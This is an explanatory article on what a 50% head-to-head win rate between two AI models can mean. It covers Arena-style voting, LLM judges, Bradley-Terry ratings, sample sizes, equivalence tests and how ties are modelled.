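# What a 50% head-to-head preference result says about two AI models

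## What a head-to-head preference test measures

A head-to-head preference test compares two AI models by showing someone their answers to the same prompt side by side and asking which is better. After many comparisons, the tester reports the head-to-head win rate, the share of comparisons that one of the two models won. Researchers and developers use the method mostly for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, because many chatbot requests, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer. Voting is also easy. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose pairwise comparison for their public test because it is hard to get a large crowd to follow one grading scale, but each person can pick the better of two answers.

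A 50% win rate can occur when two models are equally good, but it can also occur in several other situations, and the vote count alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

### How the test runs

The research organisation LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023, and a separate company now runs it under the name Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes its main mode. A visitor writes a prompt, and the platform sends it to two models it has drawn and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can keep chatting with both before choosing one of four votes: Model A wins, Model B wins, the two tie, or both answers are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote.

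Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations out of the vote. To protect this anonymity, Arena draws a new pair of models after every vote, and its rankings exclude votes cast after the names appear, according to its *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that contained the name of a model or its maker.

To calculate the first model's win rate, the analyst scores each comparison 1 if that model won and 0 if the second did, then takes the average. This works for decisive votes, which name a winner. Votes of "tie" or "both are bad" need a separate scoring rule, and the choice of rule can change the win rate.

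The prompt, the rater (whoever casts the vote) and the models' answers all vary from one vote to the next. On Arena, the rater also writes the prompt, and each pair of answers normally gets one vote. If p(x, r) is the probability that rater r votes for the first model on prompt x, then the underlying win rate p is the average of p(x, r) over the prompts and raters that the test draws on. The same two models could therefore have a different p with different raters or a different mix of prompts.

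Other tests use the same basic method but differ in the details. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had users upload their own datasets and compare two complete data analyses, which the platform randomly assigned to positions A and B. It collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. Since a vote alone doesn't show why a user preferred an analysis, users could also give a reason. The most common reason was "more complete".

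### When a model does the voting

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so many tests use an LLM judge, an AI model acting as the rater. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used automated tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Each has a fixed list of prompts (805 in AlpacaEval, 500 in Arena-Hard) and a fixed baseline model. The judge compares the candidate's answer with the baseline's on every prompt, and the candidate's score is its win rate. A score of 50% therefore means that this judge preferred the candidate's answers as often as the baseline's on that list of prompts.

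*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a typical procedure. The judge receives the request and the two answers without model names, writes a short justification, and gives a verdict of A, B or tie. It then repeats this with the answers in the opposite order, since an LLM judge may favour whichever answer comes first. If both verdicts pick the same model, that model wins. Any other combination counts as a tie.

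LLM judges are cheaper than human raters but not equivalent to them. Han and Kim had five judge models vote on 4,000 Arena comparisons that already had a human vote. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The median across the five judges was 0.22. Some of the disagreement may come from the judges' biases and some from carelessness or idiosyncrasy in the human votes, but the data cannot separate the two because each comparison had only one human vote. People and judges also seem to prefer different things. When Sun and colleagues gave 500 of their pairs to three LLM judges, people chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the judges did on average, while the judges tended to prefer analyses with more tool calls and more generated files. Two models could therefore tie among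 human raters while one clearly wins with an LLM judge, or the reverse, without either result being a mistake.

### An even result

Suppose two models, A and B, each win 500 of 1,000 decisive votes. (From here on, the letters refer to the models, not the sides of the screen.) A's observed win rate is 0.5, and its preference margin, δ = p − 1/2, is zero. Because 1,000 votes are only a sample, the underlying win rate may be a few points higher or lower.

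The figure measures how often raters preferred A, not by how much. Suppose A's 500 wins were all narrow, with slightly better phrasing here and there, while B's 500 wins came on prompts where A's answer was useless. The count would still be 500 to 500. If A's answers instead matched B's except for one small improvement that every rater noticed and liked, A would win all 1,000 votes. An Arena vote doesn't record the size of a preference, but some tests do. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for generating hypotheses, has an LLM judge give one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other, which are scored 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.

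An even count also doesn't show that either model is good. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions never changed. Raters became harder to satisfy but didn't change their minds about which model was better. In the fourteen pairs that raters compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across the pairs in the study, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

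### Five ways to reach 500 votes each

The models may be equally good. Strictly, this means that their answers to each prompt have equal merit, and the votes split for small reasons that vary from rater to rater.

A second possibility is that each model is better at something and the advantages cancel. Suppose 500 of the prompts ask for computer code and 500 for prose, and A wins 400 of the coding comparisons and 100 of the prose comparisons. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) treats an overall win rate as a weighted sum of the win rates in separate categories of prompt. Here the sum is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, because A's preference margins of +0.3 on code and −0.3 on prose cancel. Someone who only wants code would be wrong to treat the models as interchangeable.

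Preferences can also cancel out across raters. If A writes long, thorough answers and B writes short ones, and half the raters want thoroughness while the other half want brevity, the total is again 500 to 500, even though hardly any rater finds the two models equally good. This is persistent disagreement, because the split would remain if you asked each rater again. Cancelling strengths, where the preferred model varies by prompt, and persistent disagreement, where it varies by rater, are both forms of heterogeneity, which is real variation in which model raters prefer.

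Raters may also have no preference between the answers. In a forced choice, where ties are not allowed, an indifferent rater must still pick a winner and may do so more or less at random. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that the data then record a forced pick in the same way as a clear preference, whether the rater was torn between two serious considerations or thought the difference too small to matter. Indifference does not imply that the answers are equally good, since a rater who cannot check a legal citation may have no preference between a real one and an invented one. Arena (formerly LMArena) tells visitors that there is no pressure to vote if they are unsure, so some indifference never appears in its data.

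Finally, the votes may be noisy: the same rater might vote differently if shown the same two answers again. People skim, get tired and press the wrong button, and an LLM judge can return a different verdict on a second run. If every vote were random, the count would be close to 500 to 500 however good or bad the models were. Some random voting mixed in with real preferences moves the win rate closer to 50%.

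*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that an exact 50% result in anonymous forced-choice votes is equally compatible with pure noise, a lasting split between raters, and complete indifference. Collecting more votes of the same kind therefore won't make these possibilities easier to tell apart.

More than one of the five explanations can be true at once. Equal quality describes the models, while indifference and noise describe the raters. Two equally good models may well leave raters indifferent, and indifferent raters who must choose will often choose differently the next time, so all three can be true together. Persistent disagreement involves both models and raters, since it requires models that differ and raters who value the difference in opposite ways. Strict equality does rule out cancelling strengths, because a model that is better at code and worse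 at prose is not equal to its rival on either. If equal quality means only that the models are equally good on average, both explanations can be true.

A mixture is probably more realistic than any pure case. Suppose raters see no difference on 600 of the 1,000 prompts and pick at random, so each model gets about 300 votes. A wins 160 of the 200 coding prompts, and B wins 160 of the 200 writing prompts. A then has about 300 + 160 + 40 = 500 votes. The result is even, but each model has a large advantage on a fifth of the prompts, and raters were indifferent on the rest.

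### From win rates to ratings

A test of two models produces a single win rate, but a leaderboard has to place hundreds of models on one scale. The text leaderboard of Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026. These models form 90,951 possible pairs, so an even spread would leave only about 100 votes per pair. Models that were never in service at the same time have not been compared directly.

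Arena fills the gaps with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single strength, s, and makes the probability of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

If the strengths are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability is one half. A's odds of beating B are exp(sA − sB). Analysts cannot observe the strengths, so they estimate them by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. The estimate also uses votes from matchups with other models, so the rating gap between A and B may not be exactly zero even though they split their own votes 500 to 500. Giving each model a single strength is a strong assumption, because it leaves no way to represent A being better at code and B at prose.

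Leaderboards usually print these strengths as Elo points, after the rating system used in chess. Arena began with the chess method itself, which updates a rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December 2023 update on the platform, its operators explained the change to Bradley-Terry: most language models do not change between games, and the platform has the full history of votes, so it can estimate all the strengths together. They reported more stable ratings as a result. The familiar scale stayed. *ArtifactArena* (2026), which ranks models by the objects they design, gives the conversion as

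R = 1000 + (400/ln 10) × s

so that one unit of strength is worth about 174 points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of about 91%. The starting value is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) uses 1500 in place of 1000, and only differences between ratings carry meaning.

On Arena's November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. Seven points are a difference in strength of 7 × ln 10/400, or about 0.040, for which the formula gives a win probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.040)), or about 0.51. At that rate, Carbon would win about 510 of every 1,000 votes against Argon, a lead too small for 1,000 votes to establish. Arena also adjusts its ratings for style, so the raw votes between these two models might look a little different.

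## How many votes it takes to show that two models are close

Finding no difference between two models does not show that the difference is small. Model A might win 50% of the decisive votes in two tests, one with 1,000 votes and one with 100. A standard statistical test would find no evidence of a preference in either, but the 100-vote test could easily have missed a large preference.

A confidence interval shows how large a gap between two models is still consistent with an even split of the votes. If the votes are independent, the observed win rate varies from one sample to the next with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the underlying win rate and n is the number of votes. For 500 wins in 1,000 votes, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000), or about 0.0158. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, from 46.9% to 53.1%. Intervals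 calculated this way contain the underlying rate in about 95% of tests. A win rate of 53.1% corresponds to a lead of about 22 Elo points, so model A could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points behind model B to 22 points ahead.

If model A wins 50 of 100 votes against model B, the standard error is 5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 40.2% to 59.8%, or about 69 Elo points either way. Raters might therefore prefer either model in almost three out of five comparisons. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving the width of the interval takes four times as many votes.

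### Votes needed to detect a preference

To plan a test, the tester chooses a significance level and a power. The significance level is the chance of declaring a difference when the underlying rate is exactly 50%, and it is usually set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. The calculation below uses 90% power.

Near an even result, the standard error is about 1/(2√n). At the 5% level, the tester declares a difference if the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half. Suppose the underlying rate is actually 1/2 + δ. In 90% of samples, the observed rate will be higher than a point 1.28 standard errors below that. For 90% power, this point has to reach the threshold, so δ must be at least 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

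δ = 3.24/(2√n), which gives n = 3.24²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

| Preference margin δ | Underlying win rate | Rating gap in Elo points | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60% | 70 | about 260 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 35 | about 1,050 |
| 0.02 | 52% | 14 | about 6,600 |

With 1,000 votes, a tester would detect an underlying rate of 52% only about a quarter of the time. Detecting Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon, a δ of about 0.01, would take some 26,000 direct votes. Random voting makes δ smaller, so even more votes are needed.

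Lee (2026) used this formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* to check whether real tests collect enough votes. Lee calculated the preference margin for each of the 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that had at least 200 decisive votes. The median margin was 0.321, a win rate of 82%, which takes only 26 votes to detect. But six of the 34 pairs, or 17.6%, had margins of at most 0.10. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which requires about 506 votes, slightly more than the maximum of 500 that Lee gives for a typical Arena comparison. These are best-case numbers because Lee left out ties.

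Close pairs are probably more common among the models people choose between now. On Arena's leaderboard of 22 November 2026, only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first-placed model would beat the fifteenth about 55% of the time, so every pair in the top fifteen has a margin of 0.05 or less.

Lee also compared Arena with MT-Bench, a fixed set of 80 questions, with experts judging the answers. For model pairs that appeared in both, win rates varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena. Lee concludes that curated prompts make differences easier to detect, and in random samples of 50 votes per pair, the typical difference was clearer on MT-Bench. But among the pairs with the most votes, MT-Bench had a slightly smaller median margin than Arena (0.285 against 0.321) and a slightly larger share of close pairs (3 of 15). The 1.5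 figure may also be too high, because almost every Arena prompt had just one vote per pair. The win rate on such a prompt could only be 0 or 1, so any randomness in the vote counted as variation between prompts.

Lee's main conclusion is that human evaluations are often inconclusive because they have too few votes rather than because the models are equal. The calculations support the warning that small tests can miss real differences. They don't show that the close pairs differ, because an observed margin of 0.04 from a few hundred votes is also compatible with no difference.

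Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 votes to estimate the margin, then using it to calculate how many votes the full test needs. In Lee's example, a model wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the full test would need about 731 votes. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, about 66 votes would be enough, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to detect. It is safer to decide first which difference would matter and calculate the number of votes from that.

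### Showing that the difference is small

An equivalence test is designed to show that two models are close. It assumes that the win rate is at least some distance m from 50%, and the votes have to provide evidence that it is closer. An ordinary test instead assumes that the models are even and checks for evidence against that. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform almost as well as the originals, committed in advance not to treat a failure to find a difference as evidence of equivalence.

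The standard method uses two one-sided tests. With an equivalence margin m of 3 percentage points, the first tests whether the win rate could be 47% or lower, and the second whether it could be 53% or higher. The tester declares the models equivalent only if the votes rule out both, each at the 5% level. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains that the two 5% risks don't add up to 10% because two events can't happen together more often than either happens alone. If the true rate is 54%, for example, a false verdict of equivalence requires the second test to wrongly rule out rates of 53% or higher, which happens at most 5% of the time.

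The tester can calculate a 90% confidence interval, which leaves 5% on each side, and check whether it lies entirely between 47% and 53%. For A's 500 wins in 1,000 votes, the interval is 47.4% to 52.6%, so the result passes. The result of 50 wins in 100 votes fails because its interval is 41.8% to 58.2%.

That doesn't make 1,000 votes a good plan. With 504 wins, A would have failed the same test. Even if the underlying rate is exactly 50%, A will land in the passing range of 497 to 503 wins only about 18% of the time. To give an even pair a 90% chance of passing, the 3 points have to cover 1.645 standard errors for the interval and another 1.645 for chance variation in the observed rate:

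0.03 = 3.29/(2√n), which gives n ≈ 3,000

This calculation assumes independent votes and a true rate of exactly 50%. If the true rate is 51%, it is only 2 points below the upper limit, so the test needs about 5,400 votes.

A difference can be detectable but small. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25 points. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. This range excludes zero, which is some evidence of a real difference, but it lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 0.20, the same ratings would have failed the equivalence test.

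### Who should set the margin

Whether two models count as equivalent can depend heavily on the margin, so a tester who can choose the margin after seeing the data can often get the result they want. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models on prediction error. With a margin of 0.02, five pairs counted as equivalent, and with 0.03, all ten did.

The person who has to act on the result should therefore set the margin before voting starts. A statistician can calculate how many votes a 3-point margin requires, but not whether 3 points matter. A developer that wants to advertise that its model matches a rival's has an incentive to choose a wide margin. A buyer can weigh the difference against price. On Arena's leaderboard, the median task cost five cents with Carbon and three cents with Argon. A company that handles millions of routine requests might accept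 a model that loses 53% of comparisons for that saving, while a company that sells a premium writing assistant might not.

Some researchers derive the margin from data instead. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to compare eight top-scoring models, because the gap between that group and the next was 30 to 48 points. It repeated the test at 3 and 7 points. A 5-point difference is small next to that gap, but it may still matter to someone choosing within the top group. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) set the margin as a fraction of the normal variation among human annotators, on the grounds that people already tolerate that much. But careless annotators vary more, which widens the margin and makes equivalence easier to claim.

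### When votes are not independent

All of these calculations treat the votes as independent. But suppose 50 people cast the 1,000 votes, 20 each. Someone who likes short answers will tend to vote for the more concise model, so their twentieth vote adds less information than their first. The same happens when many people vote on one prompt, since an answer with an obvious error will lose most of those votes.

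If each person casts k votes and the correlation between two votes by the same person is ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

n_eff = n/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If 50 people cast 20 votes each and the correlation between votes from the same person is 0.1, the 1,000 votes give about as much information as 345 independent votes (1,000/2.9). The 95% interval for an even result widens from ±3.1 points to ±5.3. This matters when the tester wants to draw conclusions about people in general, in which case recruiting new people and collecting new prompts helps more than asking the same people again. Repeated votes are more useful if the only question is what these 50 people prefer.

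Lee checked whether votes on the same prompt made Arena's intervals too narrow and found almost no effect, as expected when over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair appeared only once. The check does not cover repeated votes by the same person. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) raises that possibility. Even a weak correlation matters if all the votes share it. If they form one group with a correlation of 0.001, n_eff in the formula can never exceed 1,000, however many votes the tester collects.

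LLM judges have a similar problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine judges from seven model families decide, for the same 1,000 items, whether one sentence follows from another. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so the nine provided only about as much evidence as two independent judges. Adding judges to a 500-prompt test therefore doesn't multiply the evidence by the number of judges.

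### Arena's rank spread

Leaderboards also have to show which models are too close to rank with confidence. In November 2025, LMArena began publishing a rank spread, the range of ranks a model could plausibly hold given the confidence intervals around all the ratings. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above its lower bound. LMArena had previously shown only the best possible rank, which favored new models with few votes and wide intervals.

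For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (High) were one point apart on 22 November 2026, at 1,504 and 1,503. Arena's leaderboard from a few days earlier listed the same ratings, with intervals of ±4 and ±3. Fable 5's interval ran from 1,500 to 1,508. Two models, Carbon and Argon, had intervals entirely above 1,508, so Fable 5 could rank no higher than third. Nine models, including those two, had intervals reaching above 1,500, so it could rank no lower than tenth. Opus 4.6 could rank anywhere from third to eleventh.

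Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen because the models are close or because their ratings are uncertain. The intervals for Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are narrow. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the one-point gap between them has a 95% interval of about ±5 points, which corresponds to a win rate between 49.4% and 50.9%. That is good evidence that the models are close, provided the Bradley-Terry model describes this pair well. Finding out which one is ahead would take about 1.3 million direct votes. By contrast, Molmo 2 8B had only 819 votes, an interval of ±21 and a rank spread from 225th to 295th. It overlaps with dozens of models because its rating is uncertain.

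Two models' rank spreads can also overlap even when the data support a difference between them. In the same table, Argon had 1,522 ± 5 points and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1,511 ± 6. Their rank spreads were first to third and first to eighth, so Arena counted them as tied. If the errors are independent, however, the 11-point gap has a margin of about ±8, so its interval excludes zero. Checking whether two separate intervals overlap is a stricter test than calculating one interval for the difference.

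More votes narrow the intervals, but new votes may not measure the same thing as the old ones. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), this narrowed the intervals but also shifted the mix of prompts towards longer and harder ones and towards coding. As a result, an unchanged model's rating can change.

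### How few votes can change the top rank

Huang and colleagues also tested the top of the ranking by searching for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the ratings.

In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on older models, removing two votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4 (0125-preview) to another (1106-preview). Both votes were losses by the 1106 version to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley-Terry model gives such losses a low probability, so each one lowers the rating more than a loss to a close rival would. The votes may have been mistakes or genuine preferences, and the method gives no reason to discard them.

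Ranking by confidence intervals made the result harder to change, but removing 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. Both figures describe the worst case. When the researchers instead removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials, the leader stayed the same in 77.

A lead that depends on two votes is to be expected when two models have almost equal ratings. In a direct test that ended 501 to 499, removing three of the winner's votes would also reverse the order. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by more, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

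## What ties mean and how they are counted

The calculations so far have used only votes for one model or the other. But raters often choose neither, and the tester has to decide what to do with those votes before reporting a win rate.

Suppose model A wins 450 of 1,000 comparisons with model B, loses 450 and ties 100. In another test, A wins 100, loses 100 and ties 800. A's win rate is 50% in both tests, whether the tester drops the ties or counts each one as half a win. But a user given one of the two answers at random would get the answer they liked less 45% of the time in the first test and only 10% of the time in the second.

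### Three rules for counting ties

When wins and losses are unequal, the score depends on the rule. Suppose A wins 200 comparisons, ties 300 and loses 500.

| Rule | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 500/1,000 = 50% | 800/1,000 = 80% |
| A tie is half a win | 350/1,000 = 35% | 650/1,000 = 65% |
| Ties dropped | 200/700 = 29% | 500/700 = 71% |

Under the "wins or ties" rule, A scores 50% even though it lost two and a half times as often as it won. This rule counts every tie for both models, so their scores add up to 130%. Two evenly matched models would each score 50% plus half the tie rate, which is 65% here. In the two tests above, A would score 55% and 90%.

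The other two rules, dropping ties and counting each as half a win, always put the same model ahead but can give different margins. If t is the share of ties and δ is A's preference margin among decisive votes, counting ties as half a win gives a margin of (1 − t)δ. In the example, this changes A's margin from −0.214 to −0.15. A trails by 159 Elo points if the tester drops the ties and by 108 if the tester counts them as half a win.

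The confidence interval shrinks by the same factor. In the test with 800 ties, dropping them leaves 200 votes and a 95% interval from 43.1% to 56.9%. Counting them as half gives 48.6% to 51.4%. The second interval contains no extra information about which model raters prefer, because counting ties as half compresses the whole scale to a fifth of its size. But the choice of rule can decide an equivalence test. With a margin of 3 percentage points, these two models pass if ties count as half and fail if the tester drops them. The tester should therefore fix both the tie rule and the margin before voting starts.

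Counting ties as half a win shrinks the margin between two models, but it also shrinks the standard error, which is easy to overlook. Lee found that the margin that a tenth of Arena's well-sampled pairs fall below drops from 0.133 when ties are excluded to 0.105 when they count as half, and concluded that a test would need 300 votes instead of 186. But the 186 are decisive votes, and a tester would have to collect some ties along the way to get them. Lee also arrived at 300 without accounting for the fact that scores vary less when many of them are exactly one half. The drop in the margin implies that about 21% of votes were ties, and at that rate a test needs roughly 235 comparisons under either rule.

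### GDPval counts wins and ties together

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses the "wins or ties" rule. AI models did 220 tasks from 44 occupations, and professionals in each occupation compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each model did every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, making nine comparisons per task. Graders rated 47.6% of the work from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the expert's.

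The human expert therefore won the other 52.4% outright. The paper describes the models as approaching parity with experts, but under this rule 50% means parity only if there are no ties. If 10% of Claude's comparisons were ties, for example, it won 37.6%. Its score would be 42.6% if ties counted as half a win and 41.8% if they were dropped.

People who repeat a figure can leave out how ties were counted. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) correctly reported 47.6% as the share of work that was as good as or better than an expert's. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the same figure as how often the AI "did better", a phrase that leaves out ties.

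The paper doesn't treat ties consistently either. Its cost analysis defines the win rate as how often graders rated the model's work better than the human's, and gives GPT-5 a rate of 39.0%. But TechRadar quotes 38.8% for GPT-5 from the main results, which include ties. Wins alone should not exceed wins plus ties, so the 39.0% probably includes ties too. When the researchers measured agreement between graders, they used a third rule and scored a tie as 0.5.

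Counting ties as successes makes sense if the question is whether a model's work could replace an expert's, since equally good work would do. In the cost analysis, a professional reviews the model's work and redoes the task if the work isn't good enough. The average task takes a person 404 minutes, and the review takes 109. If the professional accepts 39% of GPT-5's work, the job goes 1.12 times as fast as without the model. If 9 of those 39 points were ties and the professional redid those tasks too, the figure would fall to about 1.02. But when someone is choosing between two AI models, there is usually no reason to count all the ties as successes for one of them.

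OpenAI's later GDPval results also combine wins and ties. The top model now scores roughly 74%, which means it lost about 26% of its comparisons. It won more often than it lost if ties made up less than about 48% of comparisons.

### Adding ties to the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties, so Chiang and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side. Two older extensions of Bradley-Terry do assign ties a probability. Both use the difference in strength between the two AI models, d = sA − sB.

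C. R. Rao's name is sometimes attached to the first, but P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published it in 1967:

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + exp(−(d − η)))

P(B wins) = 1/(1 + exp(d + η))

P(tie) = (exp(2η) − 1) × P(A wins) × P(B wins)

Suppose a rater forms an impression of how much better A's answer is, equal to d plus random variation. The rater votes for A if the impression is above η, for B if it is below −η, and for a tie if it falls in between. The tie parameter η is therefore the smallest difference a rater will act on. If η is zero, there are no ties and the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

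Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, has a tie parameter ν:

P(A wins) = exp(d/2)/(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

P(tie) = ν/(exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

B's probability of winning is the same as A's with the sign of d reversed. Setting ν to zero again gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Both formulas make ties likeliest between equals. In Davidson's, the sum exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) is smallest when d = 0, so the probability of a tie is highest there. In the Rao-Kupper formula, multiplying out the two winning probabilities gives

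1/(1 + exp(2η) + exp(η) × (exp(d) + exp(−d)))

and this is also largest when d = 0. The formulas differ in how quickly ties become rarer as the gap grows. The table sets each tie parameter so that equal models tie 20% of the time (η ≈ 0.41 and ν = 0.5).

| A's lead in Elo points | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 | 15% | 18% |
| 400 | 7% | 13% |

Dropping ties is safe under Davidson's formula, where A's odds of winning a decisive vote are exp(d) whatever the value of ν, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Under the Rao-Kupper formula, dropping ties exaggerates the gap. In the table's example, A would win 80% of the decisive votes with a 200-point lead, while the Bradley-Terry formula gives 76%.

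For each of the two tests at the start of this section, both formulas estimate that the two models are equally strong, and only the tie parameter differs between the tests. In the Rao-Kupper formula, η is about 0.20 in the test with 100 ties and 2.20 in the test with 800. A leaderboard that publishes only strengths omits this difference.

### The factored tie model

A formula with a single tie parameter gives the same tie rate to any two pairs of models with the same strength gap. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,374,996 Arena comparisons between 129 models. Ties made up 20.4% of the comparisons, and both formulas had errors of more than 10% on ties.

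One solution would be to give each of the 3,455 pairs its own tie parameter. But many pairs have few votes, so the parameters would fit a lot of random variation. Ameli and colleagues instead gave each model a short list of numbers, g, and combined the lists for each pair:

η(A, B) = g(A)·φ(B) + g(B)·φ(A)

The φ lists are fixed in advance, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The same list g(A) helps determine how often A ties with every opponent, so votes comparing A with other models also improve the estimate of how often A and B tie. With ten numbers per model, there are 1,290 tie parameters instead of 3,455.

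This fits the data much better, though the size of the improvement depends on the test. On the data that the researchers used to fit the Rao-Kupper formula, using 20 numbers per model reduced the typical error in a pair's predicted tie count from 103.5 votes to 16.8. On the 10% of the data they held back, ten numbers per model reduced the error from 67.4 to 32.1. With 20, the error was 66.4, barely better than with a single parameter, which is a sign of overfitting. The paper also claims a reduction of two orders of magnitude, but this seems to refer to each model's overall tie rate in the data used for fitting.

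The improvement on held-back data is also concentrated in the pairs with the most votes, which count most towards these errors. The ten-number version did no better than the original Rao-Kupper formula on a measure that weights every pair equally. A simpler version of Davidson's formula, with one number per model, improved on both measures, and its tie error fell from 70.0 to 42.7.

Better tie predictions had little effect on the rankings. Ameli and colleagues compared 30 versions of the rating models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and every pair of rankings scored at least 0.96. The results show that two equally close pairs of AI models can have different tie rates. But the extra parameters are assigned to the AI models, so they cannot show how much the tie rate depends on the prompt.

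### Do closer models tie more often?

*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ties mostly reflect the prompt. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly, and the rater will have little reason to prefer either answer.

The researchers tested this on three sets of Arena votes: about 106,000 on text, 24,000 on search and 30,000 on images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. They predicted a tie whenever the two models' chances of winning were close enough. Then they repeated the process without updating the ratings after ties.

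Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved the predictions, even though the test still included ties. The average relative gain in accuracy ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across four rating systems, and was 1.1% for an online version of the Bradley-Terry model. On the search votes, for example, that version's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using fewer votes.

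This is evidence against the usual way of updating ratings after a tie, which moves the two models' ratings closer together, but it doesn't show that ties contain no information. TrueSkill, the only one of the four systems with a built-in range for ties like Rao-Kupper's, gained the least from ignoring ties.

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. A tie was 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0 as on other prompts. If 35% of votes on other prompts were ties, about 48% would be ties on the easiest ones. For the most objective prompts, the ratio was 1.35. Simple factual questions are often both easy and objective, so these may partly be the same effect. Most other scores made no clear difference, although the most subjective prompts produced fewer ties.

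Ties were barely more common between models with similar ratings. When the researchers grouped all 106,000 text votes by the gap between the two ratings, the risk ratio for a tie stayed near 1 except in the widest tenth of gaps, where it was 0.89 to 0.96.

Lee found a much stronger link between the share of ties and the preference margin in the same 34 well-sampled Arena pairs, with a correlation of −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all the pairs and 21.1% among the six closest. With only 34 pairs, a 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.76 to −0.29, and that treats the pairs as independent even though some share a model. It is fairly clear that closer pairs tie more often, but the strength of the link is uncertain.

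One possible explanation is that Lee's pairs covered a wider range of gaps. The median pair in Lee's data had a win rate of 82%, or a gap of about 265 Elo points. Tang and colleagues grouped gaps by percentile, so their result does not show how large the gaps were in points. If most were small, even the tie formulas would predict a nearly constant tie rate. For example, if equal models tie 35% of the time, the Rao-Kupper formula predicts 33% at a gap of 100 points and 26% at 200, while Davidson's predicts 34% and 32%.

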